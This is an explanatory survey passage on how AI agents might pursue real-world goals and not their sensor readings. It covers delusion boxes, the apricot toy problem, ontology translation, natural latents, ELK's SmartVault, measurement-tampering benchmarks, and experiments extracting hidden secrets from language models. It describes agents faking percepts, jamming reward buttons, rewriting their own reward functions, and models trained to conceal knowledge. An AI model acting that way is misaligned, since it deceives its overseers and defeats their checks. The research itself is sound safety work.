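The sketch assumes that the agent has already learned a model of the world. A person puts a sandwich in the room while the agent watches, and the designers record which state the agent's model infers. They call this goal state *G*. They also need a function φ that reduces any state *s* to a short list of numbers. The agent's utility is then

*U*(*s*) = −‖φ(*s*) − φ(*G*)‖²

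which is highest, at 0, when the agent's summary of the world matches its summary of the goal state. Nobody has to define a sandwich, but φ has to keep whatever makes *G* a good state and drop the rest, such as the time of day and the person who brought the sandwich.

Taylor and colleagues test the idea on two states. In state A, the agent has put a real sandwich in the room. In state B, it has put a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and tricked the person into pressing the button. Both states produce the same percepts, so a φ computed from the current percept would give them the same utility. For the agent to rank A above B, φ(A) must be close to φ(*G*) and φ(B) must be far from it.

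They propose choosing φ so that a simple function of φ(*s*) predicts the percepts that will follow from *s* under various actions. If the agent moved the camera, it would see a sandwich from a new angle in state A and the edge of a sheet of paper in state B. (The paper accidentally swaps the two states here.) Since A and B lead to different percepts, a φ that predicts well should give them different values.

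Giving a real sandwich and a picture of one different values of φ is not quite enough, because utility also depends on how far apart the values are. Suppose φ has two components, one for whether the object is a sandwich and one for how bright the room is, and that φ(*G*) = (1, 1). A real sandwich in a dark room is (1, 0) and a picture in a bright room is (0, 1), so both have a utility of −1. Doubling the scale of the brightness component lowers the real sandwich's utility to −4 but leaves the picture's at −1, so the agent prefers the picture. Predictions are just as good as before, because the predictor can halve the brightness value before using it. The predictive criterion therefore makes φ distinguish a sandwich from a picture, but does not determine how much that difference affects utility.

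### The complete virtual reality

State C is harder because the agent will never perceive anything that distinguishes it from state A. In C, the agent has unplugged the camera and the scale and connected itself to a delusion box, which it has programmed to produce exactly the percepts that would follow from A, whatever the agent does next. If φ is chosen only to predict future percepts, φ(C) may therefore equal φ(A). In Kosoy's terms, A and C are the same instrumental state.

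This happens only if the agent cannot leave the box. If it could still plug the camera back in and see an empty table, C and A would predict different percepts for that action, so separating them in φ would improve prediction. The predictive criterion can therefore count against delusions the agent can undo, but not those it has made permanent.

Taylor and colleagues admit that it is unclear why a system would build a virtual world when making a sandwich is much easier. They think a system is more likely to build one when the real task is very difficult.

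### Testing the slow-feature step

To separate C from A, Taylor and colleagues suggest looking at how the agent reached C. Let C⁻ be the state just before the agent enters the box. The agent can perhaps still back out and see that there is no sandwich, so C⁻ and A predict different percepts, and φ(C⁻) should be far from φ(A). If φ(C) is nevertheless close to φ(A), φ must have jumped as the agent entered the box. They propose restricting φ to "slow" features, which do not make such jumps.

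The triangle inequality supports this for a single step:

‖φ(C) − φ(A)‖ ≥ ‖φ(C⁻) − φ(A)‖ − ‖φ(C) − φ(C⁻)‖

If C⁻ is at distance *D* from A, and no step can move φ by more than δ, then C is at least *D* − δ from A, or 0.9 when *D* = 1 and δ = 0.1. Utility depends on the distance to *G*, so if φ(A) is within η of φ(*G*), A has higher utility than C whenever *D* > δ + 2η. In effect, the restriction makes φ retain information about what was true when the box closed, even though that information doesn't help predict anything inside.

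Many small steps can defeat the restriction. The guaranteed distance shrinks by δ with each step, so after *n* more steps in the box it is only *D* − (*n* + 1)δ. With the same figures, the distance reaches zero after nine steps. The restriction lets φ drift towards φ(A) while the agent waits, and the predictive criterion does not stop this. The agent could also enter the box gradually, for example by making the exit a little less reliable at each step, so that the percepts it can expect change smoothly from those of an empty table to those of a sandwich.

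A smaller δ would slow the drift, but it would also slow the agent's recognition of real success. If honest work can turn a state at distance *D* from A into A in as few as *m* steps, φ has to cover that distance in *m* steps, so δ must be at least *D*/*m*. About *m* steps in the box could then also be enough for φ to drift to A. The restriction can therefore stop a delusion from producing utility sooner than honest work, but an agent might still choose the delusion if its honest work would probably fail.

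Existing methods for finding slow features do not even limit single jumps. Taylor and colleagues refer to slow feature analysis, which Wiskott and Sejnowski introduced in 2002. As *Incremental Slow Feature Analysis* (2011) defines it, the method looks for features with the smallest average squared rate of change, subject to each having a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For data in separate time steps, *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?* (2024) gives the quantity to minimise as

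Δ(*y*) = average of (*y*(*t* + 1) − *y*(*t*))²

A feature that is −1 for 5,000 steps and +1 for the next 5,000 satisfies both constraints. Its Δ is 4/9,999, or about 0.0004, because the average spreads its one large jump over the whole series. The method would rate this feature as extremely slow, even if the jump came at the moment the agent entered the box. The argument needs a limit on the largest change, which a small average does not guarantee.

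A preference for slowness can also select the wrong features. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) reports tests of systems that learn by predicting their own summaries of images, in a simple world with a moving dot and a distracting background. The summaries recorded the dot's position well when the background changed at every step, but failed to when it stayed fixed. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) suggests that this happens because a background that differs between recordings but stays the same within each one makes the future easy to predict. In the extreme case, called slow-feature collapse in *H-JEPA* (2026), the summary depends only on the background and never changes within an episode. A φ like this would record only the wallpaper, so the agent would get the same utility whatever it did about the sandwich.

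*Contrast encodes inductive bias* offers one partial remedy by having the system tell apart moments from the same recording, so it can't rely on the background they share. This discourages one kind of useless slow feature, but it does not train φ to retain information about what lay outside a delusion box.

### Planners that already use the formula

Nobody seems to have published a test of φ as Taylor and colleagues describe it, with a delusion box available to the agent. But the formula is now common in robotics. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure. An encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, a predictor forecasts how the list will change under a sequence of actions, and a planner looks for the sequence whose predicted result has the smallest squared distance from the encoding of a goal image.

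The encoder works on images, not on inferred states as in the 2016 sketch, so a perfect photograph in front of the lens would score as well as the real scene. *State2State* (2026) describes a similar substitution in training language-model agents. Because the full state of many environments is inaccessible, it defines a target state by an observation and checks whether the current observation matches it. The goal is a percept in both cases, despite the term "target state".

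These planners provide evidence on whether distance in a learned representation measures progress well. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) tested this on recorded data and found two separate failures.

*LeWorldModel* (2026), a system that learns to predict encodings from raw images, did worse on distant goals in a simulated maze. It reached 50% of goals that were 50 steps away, but only 13% of those 200 steps away. Given two neighbouring positions about six moves from the goal, the squared distance between encodings identified the nearer one 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Searching harder for plans didn't help, because the planner was ranking them by this nearly meaningless score.

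The other failure, which they call focus, closely resembles the earlier dark-room example. In nine simulated tasks where a robot arm has to move an object, shifting the arm by 5 cm changed the score 2.6 to 14 times as much as leaving the object off its target. A planner using this score solved none of 72 episodes, even with a perfect simulator in place of its learned predictor. A simple linear readout could locate the object from the same encodings, but the distance used for scoring gave the object's position too little weight.

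Sakib and colleagues corrected both failures without changing the encoder, by having the agent aim for a nearby recorded image on a route to the goal. This raised long-range success in the maze from 13% to 85%. With nearby images from a demonstration as targets, the robot arm solved 65 of the 72 episodes. The remedy relies on recordings of someone or something doing the task honestly, and it doesn't address tampering, because the targets remain images. It also suggests that the single goal state *G* in the 2016 sketch may not be enough to define a goal, even before the agent has a chance to cheat.

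### An apricot on a plate

*Environmental goals*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote, gives a version of the problem that one could program. The designers want an apricot on a plate. The agent receives a camera image, and a person presses a button to reward it when they see an apricot. Like the food-serving agent, it could therefore get its reward through fakery or tampering.

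In the toy version, hidden variables *E*₁ to *E*ₙ describe the environment, and *E*₁ is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. The agent's main percept *S* is a complicated function of these variables, like a camera image, and its reward *R* is a simple percept that depends on the variables and on its action. At first the designers restrict the agent's actions, perhaps by clipping every number it outputs to between 0 and 0.5. Within that range, the agent can affect only the variables up to *E*ₘ. The others stay at zero, and while they do,

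*R* = *E*₁

The designers then widen the range of actions. Some settings of the remaining variables now yield reward without an apricot, and do so more easily than producing apricots does. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent would presumably learn to produce apricots at first and later switch to the easier source of reward.

A solution would be an agent that behaves as if it wanted *E*₁ to be 1 and uses its new actions to achieve this more effectively. Requiring improvement rules out the trivial answer of stopping the agent from learning once it can make apricots. For example, suppose the restricted agent succeeds in making an apricot 60% of the time, and its new actions would let it either succeed 90% of the time or jam the button so that it always gives reward. An agent that had stopped learning would stay at 60%, so it would not count as a solution.

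| Agent | Apricots with restricted actions | Apricots with wide actions | Reward with wide actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises *R* | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Stops learning | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Maximises *E*₁ | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The three agents are identical in the restricted phase, so no test there could tell them apart. Only the last one meets the demand.

Arbital adds that the agent must at some point also be able to interfere with *S*, as an AI could by putting a television screen in front of its camera. Otherwise some part of the image might always match *E*₁, and an agent that had only learned to control that part of the image would appear to have solved the problem.

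### Finding the cause behind the labels

The article proposes two approaches. One is causal identification, which treats the apricot as a hidden cause of the agent's percepts. Researchers would assume that the environment has the structure of a causal network, find a way to single out *E*₁ while the agent is passive and cannot interfere, and then build an agent that keeps optimising *E*₁ when it has more actions available. Arbital's companion page, *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, suggests a demonstration in which an algorithm that can form concepts at any level of its causal model, including raw percepts, still pursues the external cause when it could deceive itself.

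The main obstacle is that the labels have many causes. In an example from Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016), one person puts objects on a pedestal and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry. The strawberry affects the second person's eyes, then their judgement, then the finger on the button. Concepts nearer the end of this chain fit the labels better. If the second person slips on a banana peel and presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, the label fits "whatever gets the button pressed" but not "strawberry".

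More data makes this worse. Suppose ten of 1,000 labels are wrong. The hypothesis that positive labels mean strawberries, with a 1% error rate, gives the full set of labels a probability of about 2⁻⁸¹. The hypothesis that positive labels mean a pressed button gives it a probability of 1, assuming the agent's model includes the button. Under a prior like AIXI's, the strawberry hypothesis can be the more probable one only if its description is at least 81 bits shorter. With 10,000 labels and the same error rate, it would have to be about 808 bits shorter.

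Experiments by the agent don't help either. If it presses the button itself with no strawberry present, it gets another positive label, which favours the wrong hypothesis. Yudkowsky suggests designing the algorithm to look for a direct relation between object and label that does not pass through its model of the person. But a sufficiently detailed concept of a strawberry might implicitly include everything that makes this person believe something is a strawberry. He proposes limiting the concept's complexity once the agent has learned it well enough, and thinks the difficulty does not look impossible to overcome.

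*Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski's reply to the 2016 agenda, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It considers a system that learns a model of the world purely by prediction and separately learns a classifier that picks out the good states of that model. If the goal is to build bridges, such a system might well reject a new way of fooling itself because the plan involves no bridge, which is the right reason. If the model changes, the designers can retrain the classifier on the original examples. But the hypothesis "the situations that people labelled as bridge-building" will always fit those examples at least as well as actual bridge-building does. The designers cannot rule it out with counterexamples, because they would have to label the same example both positive and negative.

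Demski's tentative remedy is to ask people about imaginary cases, including worlds where nobody is present to label anything. The system would then have to explain the states of its model in terms that people understand. Research on eliciting latent knowledge, such as ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, approaches this difficulty by searching for structure inside the model.

### Training an agent not to tamper

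Learned avoidance is the more direct approach. The designers repeatedly expand the set of actions available to the agent, each time adding an easier way to obtain *R* without an apricot. During the early rounds, an extra signal *Q* indicates when the agent has obtained reward by a fake method. Later the designers switch *Q* off and continue adding actions. They hope the agent has learned a general rule against interfering with *R* and will apply it to methods it has never seen. *Q* cannot be a permanent safeguard because a capable enough agent could eventually interfere with *Q* too.

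In a remark on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky judges this approach much closer to something researchers could try with existing software, but calls it an ad hoc approach to a deep problem. It might train the agent to avoid only the interference that the agent itself causes. If a stranger began tampering with the button, Yudkowsky would be more hopeful that an agent built by successful causal identification would keep making apricots. An agent that had only learned not to tamper could find the button jammed at 1 and, because it had not jammed the button itself, have no further reason to make apricots.

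The argument is right that the two goals differ, but it compares a *successful* method of causal identification with an ordinary attempt at avoidance. Nobody has shown how to make causal identification succeed. Yudkowsky still thinks avoidance is worth trying, and that in the most optimistic case an agent might learn to identify causes in order to solve its training problem.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports later experiments relevant to avoidance, in which agents in a small grid world had an extra action that tampered with their reward. Without a penalty for tampering, 1 of 20 training runs solved the task. With a penalty of 0.01, 3 runs did, and with a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did, although in seven of those the agent still tampered at least once per episode. So a modest penalty can be enough for agents to solve the task when the designers know which action is the tampering and never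 withdraw the penalty. The toy problem concerns the case where neither condition holds.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward function in under 1% of new cases, though they had not been trained to do so. They still sometimes did this after being retrained not to game the earlier tasks. The training sequence was artificial and the rate low, but the result suggests that training a model not to cheat in familiar ways may not fully prevent it from cheating in new ones.

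### What became of the problem

Arbital describes the apricot problem as untested, and no one seems to have published an implementation since. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) poses a similar problem. It supplies a trusted dataset without tampering and a larger untrusted one that contains some. The trusted set includes no labelled examples of tampering because designers may be unable to produce realistic ones, and whatever they used to check the labels might also be deceived. This resembles the restricted phase of the toy problem, where the agent sees only honest reward, but the task is to detect tampering in existing data, not to train an agent whose abilities grow.

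The 2016 agenda soon stalled. *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, a personal statement by the researcher who led the project, reports slow progress and attributes it mainly to the difficulty of the problems. The researchers had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, but had no strong intuition about how to solve them. The project lead also doubts that the environmental goals problem has a recognisable mathematical formulation, and suggests that the obstacle is philosophical as well as technical. In July 2017, MIRI (2017) announced that Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, two of the agenda's four authors, had left.

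The toy problem avoids part of this objection because its designers write *E*₁ into the environment and can read its value at any time, so anyone running it could count the apricots. In a learned model of the real world, designers would first have to find which part of the model, if any, corresponds to the apricot.

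## Finding the intended quantity inside a learned model

Even if the designers find the part of a learned model that corresponds to food in the room and define the agent's utility on it, the agent will keep learning, and its next model may describe the room in different terms. The utility function would then have nothing to apply to, so the agent has to translate it from each model to the next. An agent that values percepts avoids this problem because its set of possible percepts stays the same when its model changes.

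### Moving a goal to a new model

An agent in this position faces what *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the set of things and states that a model uses to describe the world. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, which depends on how atoms move. If it switches to a quantum model, it may find no clearly defined atoms there.

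De Blanc works with models that have finitely many hidden states. For each action *x*, a matrix *T*ˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix *A* gives the probability of each percept in each state. The old model (subscript 0) comes with a utility function *U*, and the new one (subscript 1) has none. Let *f* be a map that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. A new state *s* then gets the utility

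*U*₁(*s*) = Σ *f*(*s*₀ | *s*) · *U*(*s*₀)

with the sum running over old states *s*₀.

To choose *f*, de Blanc adds a second map, *g*, from old states to new ones, and requires that each model be able to simulate the other as well as possible. If one translates a new state into the old model, applies an action there and translates the result back, the outcome should match what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar percepts. The maps therefore minimise

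Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ *g* *T*₀ˣ *f*) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀ *f*) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ *f* *T*₁ˣ *g*) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁ *g*)

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over the columns of the matrices. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in the second and fourth terms that doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. This version follows the description in words.)

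In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A simple search program, started from ten random points, gave this as its best map:

| Square in the new model | Square in the old model |
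|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right end of the longer corridor gets a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect. Other goals translate less cleanly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four squares, the same map would assign a utility of 1 to the fourth of the five squares and 0.496 to the middle square. That may be a reasonable compromise, but the original goal doesn't determine whether it is.

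The method compares how states behave, so it doesn't depend on their labels. If the agent began with a model its designers understood, the method would correct the reversed variable in Hibbard's first example, because only a map that swaps 0 and 1 makes that model and the learned one agree exactly.

The same feature means the method cannot distinguish things that behave alike. Suppose both models contain two sealed boxes, each either full of food or empty, and the agent's actions and percepts relate to both boxes in the same way. If the old utility function counts only the food in the first box, a map that swaps the boxes scores as well as one that doesn't.

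De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is impractical for large models. The search also found several local optima, so the agent's goal could depend on where the search began. Weighting mismatches in every state equally is another arbitrary choice in the formula. An error about the one state the designers care about counts no more than an error about a state that doesn't matter. Brightness could similarly outweigh the sandwich in the 2016 sketch of environmental goals.

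One of de Blanc's suggestions is to translate the agent's utility function, before switching the agent on, into every model it might adopt. Hibbard found that his own design gave the agent a motive to block model updates. If de Blanc's suggestion worked, it would also remove that motive, because learning would change the agent's beliefs but not its utility function.

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, shows what could happen without a translation. Programmers want a system to produce diamond. They label possible outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's initial model. When the system later adopts a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons, the tool finds no carbon in it. Every outcome looks equally worthless under the new model, so the system's choices depend on the tiny remaining probability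 it assigns to atoms being fundamental.

Suppose, for example, that the system assigns the new physics a probability of 99.9%. A factory that would make a million diamonds under the new physics and none under the old one scores 0. A strange experiment that would make a single diamond under the old physics scores 0.001, so the system abandons the factory and runs the experiment.

The system should work out that by "carbon" the programmers meant a nucleus with six protons. Soares suggests that it could infer what the labelled examples refer to the same way it infers the rest of its model, and reattach the labels whenever the model improves. Soares thinks this would need new ideas, especially about models that describe the world at several levels at once, because people rarely think of ordinary things as collections of atoms. Diamond is also an unusually easy goal. The LessWrong entry *ontology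 identification* uses it because its crisp definition avoids the complexity of human values, and the entry also assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power.

### Values that refer to a person's own concepts

Most things people want are less precisely defined than diamond. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human values are a function of latent variables in people's own models of the world. Latent variables are used in a model to explain data but are not observed directly. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are latent variables because a person infers them from light and sound.

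Wentworth's difficulty is that two facts about such values are hard to reconcile. People care about how things really are, so tricking someone into thinking their friends are happy doesn't give them what they want. But the things people care about belong to their own model of the world, which may be wrong about what exists. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to actually be happy, and if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI system should do for this person.

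The post treats a person as an ideal agent who maximises expected utility under their own model, then considers some ways an AI system might learn that utility. The system could show the person pictures of possible worlds and ask for a ranking. But if the pictures leave out a genocide in a distant country, the person won't rank that world any lower, and the system may learn only to keep atrocities out of the news. It could ask the person to rank its actions instead. The person would then have to predict the consequences with a model that might not include the action, as a premodern thinker's model might not have included genetic engineering. The system could also watch how the person behaves, but it would learn nothing about how they value things their choices never affect, such as the happiness of a stranger they will never meet.

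Wentworth concludes that the system is stuck, because the person's model may make wrong predictions and a better model may not contain the variables that the person values. This conclusion is a little too strong, because an agent can predict with its own model and translate the result into the person's terms before evaluating it, as with de Blanc's map. Wentworth's argument does establish that one needs a standard for a correct translation, and that predicting the person's judgements is the wrong standard.

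It seems possible to set a standard for translating some concepts from a person's model into a learned one. Wentworth points out that even an alien with a very different model would probably notice that trees form a repeating pattern, since examining one tree gives information about others. But the concept of a ghost has nothing to translate into, so somebody has to decide what a person who cares about ghosts would want instead.

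### When two models must share a variable

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn the remark about trees into a theorem. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have different models that give the same probabilities for two observables, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as data from two places or two times. Each agent uses its own latent variable to explain the connection between the observables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses.

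The answer involves two conditions on a latent variable Λ. One is mediation, which means that the observables are independent once Λ is known:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) · *P*(*X*₂ | Λ)

The other is redundancy, which means that either observable is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately one. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of two well-separated chunks are roughly unrelated.

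Assuming that both agents' variables satisfy mediation, Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable is also redundant. The exact case shows why redundancy is sufficient. Given Bob's variable, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are too. Redundancy makes these two equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so Bob's variable determines Alice's. Redundancy is also necessary because Bob can use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent variable. The guarantee must hold for both choices, so Alice's variable has to be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

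Real concepts meet these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version with errors, measured in bits of entropy (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). If either observable alone leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, and Bob's variable satisfies mediation exactly, then Bob's variable leaves at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Alice's variable is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch, and Bob's is the bias. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, so the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

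The result is less reassuring for the earlier food camera, which reports food 95% of the time when food is there and 10% of the time when it is not. If food and no food are equally likely, one image leaves about 0.38 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. With one image from each of two such cameras, the bound is 0.76 bits, which guarantees very little. With five images from each, the bound falls to about 0.04 bits if all the errors are independent.

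Tampering breaks that independence. Suppose a plastic sandwich fools both cameras every time, and the cameras are otherwise perfect. Both sets of images then show whether something in the room looks like a sandwich, but not whether it is food. The appearance of a sandwich therefore satisfies both conditions and the presence of food does not, so the theorem guarantees a translation for the wrong concept. To single out food, the designers would have to choose observables that the fake changes, such as what happens when somebody takes a bite. No such observables exist for food in a cupboard that nobody will ever open.

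The guarantee is also limited because Bob's variable can be the raw data. A network that stores every camera image and has no separate representation of food would count as having a variable that determines Alice's. The theorem does not supply the function that computes Alice's variable from Bob's, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. Their intuition is that systems with limited capacity will settle on natural latents anyway, since a natural latent contains no more than is needed to connect the observables. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, criticizes this line of work for having too few worked examples and for connecting the mathematics to them without enough rigor.

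### The guarded diamond

Even when a model represents the right quantity, training may produce a program that reports something else. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the building's devices. Its predictor takes in camera footage and a planned sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. People judge the forecast footage, and the system carries out the plan whose footage looks best. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

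To forecast the footage correctly in that case, the predictor must take the picture into account, so its computation probably contains the information that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues want to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that uses this computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

The obvious way to train the reporter is on simple cases where people can be confident of the answer. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that the reporter would then answer honestly in harder cases, but they describe two different reporters that would do equally well in such training. To define these reporters precisely, they assume that the predictor and the person each reason with a network of linked variables. The predictor might record what is at every point in space, while the person has a single variable for the diamond's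 location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

The direct translator computes the person's variables from the predictor's. It looks up which point contains the diamond and reports whether that point is in the vault. The human simulator takes only the actions and the forecast footage and works out what a person would conclude from them.

| What happened | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
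|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in plain view | No | No |
| A thief took it and left an undetectable picture | No | Yes |

The training data contain only the first two kinds of case, because nobody could label the third correctly. Both reporters therefore get a perfect score if the labels are correct. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator scores higher, because it reproduces their mistakes. If the system uses the human simulator's answers to choose plans, it again has a reason to tamper with the camera.

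Friedl and colleagues, whose impossibility theorem came up earlier, assume in their proofs that the agent and its developers use the same variables. They ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model. This is a version of Wentworth's problem about ghosts.

Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case. Their counterexample shows that simple training could produce the human simulator, but not how likely this is. They also consider richer datasets and ways of favouring the direct translator during training, and find counterexamples to those as well. Much of the remaining difficulty is ontology identification, because when a predictor's variables are very unlike a person's, translating them may be harder than ignoring them.

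### Real and fake diamonds in code

Experiments can help show how often training goes wrong. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, includes a miniature SmartVault. Each example is a short Python program that starts with a diamond object in a list called the vault. A "protector" and a "robber" then each run a few lines of code. Afterward, the program takes three measurements: the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the vault's contents are printed. The robber's code might take the diamond but leave a hard rock behind, and other lines might rewrite the functions that report shine and print the contents. All three measurements would then indicate that the diamond is still there, though it is gone.

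The training set has 5,000 trusted programs, whose measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. All three measurements indicate a diamond in half of the untrusted programs, made up of the 40% that are real positives, where there is a diamond, and the 10% that are fake positives, where there isn't. The researchers trained a small language model to predict the measurements and tried to build a classifier that separates real from fake positives without labels for the untrusted programs. They scored each classifier by how often it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5.

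One of their better methods uses failed tampering. When the three measurements disagree, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. The researchers therefore train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers a network computes internally), to distinguish programs with conflicting measurements from trusted ones. They hope successful tampering produces activations similar to those of failed tampering.

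On the vault programs, four methods beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how well the methods did. They write in the text that all of them fell well short of a probe trained on the true labels, but in a summary table they describe four as close to it. Results on the other three datasets were weaker.

| Dataset | What the measurements check | Result |
|---|---|---|
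| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Whether an auditor would find the money | Probing for tampering did best, but was far from perfect |
| Text that a model rewrites under listed conditions | Whether the new text has certain properties | Probing for tampering beat the baselines, but fell well short of the ceiling |
| Programs with test cases | Whether the tests pass | The baselines did better than the new methods |

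The stories are the most informative of these. A probe trained on the true labels was nearly perfect, so the model's activations did contain the answer. But some probes trained on the trusted stories, which were the easy cases, learned a different feature. They scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank the fakes above the real successes.

People or language models wrote the tampering into the examples in these datasets, so no agent was searching for a way to fool the measurements. Roger and colleagues' methods did best on the vault programs, which they consider the least realistic of the four datasets.

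### Reading hidden facts from internal states

Later experiments test whether researchers can extract a fact that a language model uses but does not state. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes on the middle layers usually gave the right answer even when the model wrote a wrong one. This is an encouraging sign that a direct translator can be found, although the researchers knew the right answers and could check which probes worked.

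Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to conceal the fact, which made it harder to extract. One family of models hints at a secret word, such as "gold", without ever writing it. Another gives advice suited to a user of a particular gender but denies knowing the user's gender. A third follows an instruction hidden in encoded text and never reveals it. A smaller language model acts as auditor and has to guess the secret.

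In ordinary conversations, information from the activations improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same information from the original models, before they were trained on the secret, gave little or no help, so the improvement came from the secret. But when the auditor asked about the secret directly, cruder methods worked better. Starting the model's reply with words like "My secret is" and letting it continue succeeded more than 90% of the time for the gender and the hidden instruction. Reading the activations was less effective because a model can refuse to answer without using the secret, and its activations may then contain no trace of it. Nearly every method failed on the secret word.

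Such a test can easily mislead. In an earlier draft of the same study, Cywiński and colleagues had not yet mixed unrelated conversations into the training data for the word and gender models. The narrow training biased the activations towards the secret, so methods that read the activations looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, replaced the specialised tools with a second language model. They insert activations from the model under study into this "oracle" and ask it a question in plain English. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers, none of which uses a model with a secret. The examples include questions about the instructions that the first model received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the point where the activations came from.

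The oracle nevertheless did better than earlier methods of reading activations on all three kinds of secret. It named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best of those methods, and identified the hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On two of the three kinds, it also matched or beat the best methods that use only the model's text. An oracle that had learned only what a reader would conclude from the visible text should have failed, because the text did not contain the secrets, so the result is some evidence against the human simulator, at least for facts this simple. But the oracle still got the word wrong about four times in five, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can also develop blind spots for particular concepts.

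That paper also describes natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026. One part of the system describes activations in words, and another reconstructs the activations from the description. A good reconstruction shows that the description preserved the information, although a person might still misread the description.

In all of these experiments, the model being examined isn't choosing its actions to influence the reader's answer. Using that answer as an agent's utility would be much more demanding. Suppose the reader wrongly reports food in only 1% of the cases where there is none, and its errors are independent. If a planner considers 500 plans that all fail to provide food, there is a 99% chance that the reader will report food for at least one of them. The planner will choose such a plan if plans that do provide food are scarce or hard to carry out.

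## What experiments with trained agents show

Most of the results so far concern ideal agents that reliably choose whatever scores highest on a stated objective. Training adjusts a neural network until its behaviour earns a high reward, but this does not guarantee that reward, or anything else in the designers' formula, becomes the network's goal, and researchers disagree about whether it would.

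### Reward as a learned goal

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that an advanced agent would try to control its own reward. Suppose designers send an agent a high reward signal whenever there is food in the room, and the agent has to infer what is being rewarded. It might conclude that it is rewarded for the presence of food, or for the arrival of the signal. No observation can refute the second hypothesis, because the reward the agent observes is always the signal it received.

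Cohen, in the follow-up essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, discusses the six assumptions behind the argument. Applied to this example, they are roughly:

1. The agent generates hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
3. It does not start with a large bias towards the food hypothesis and against the signal hypothesis.
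4. An experiment to separate the two hypotheses is possible, and cheap according to both.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

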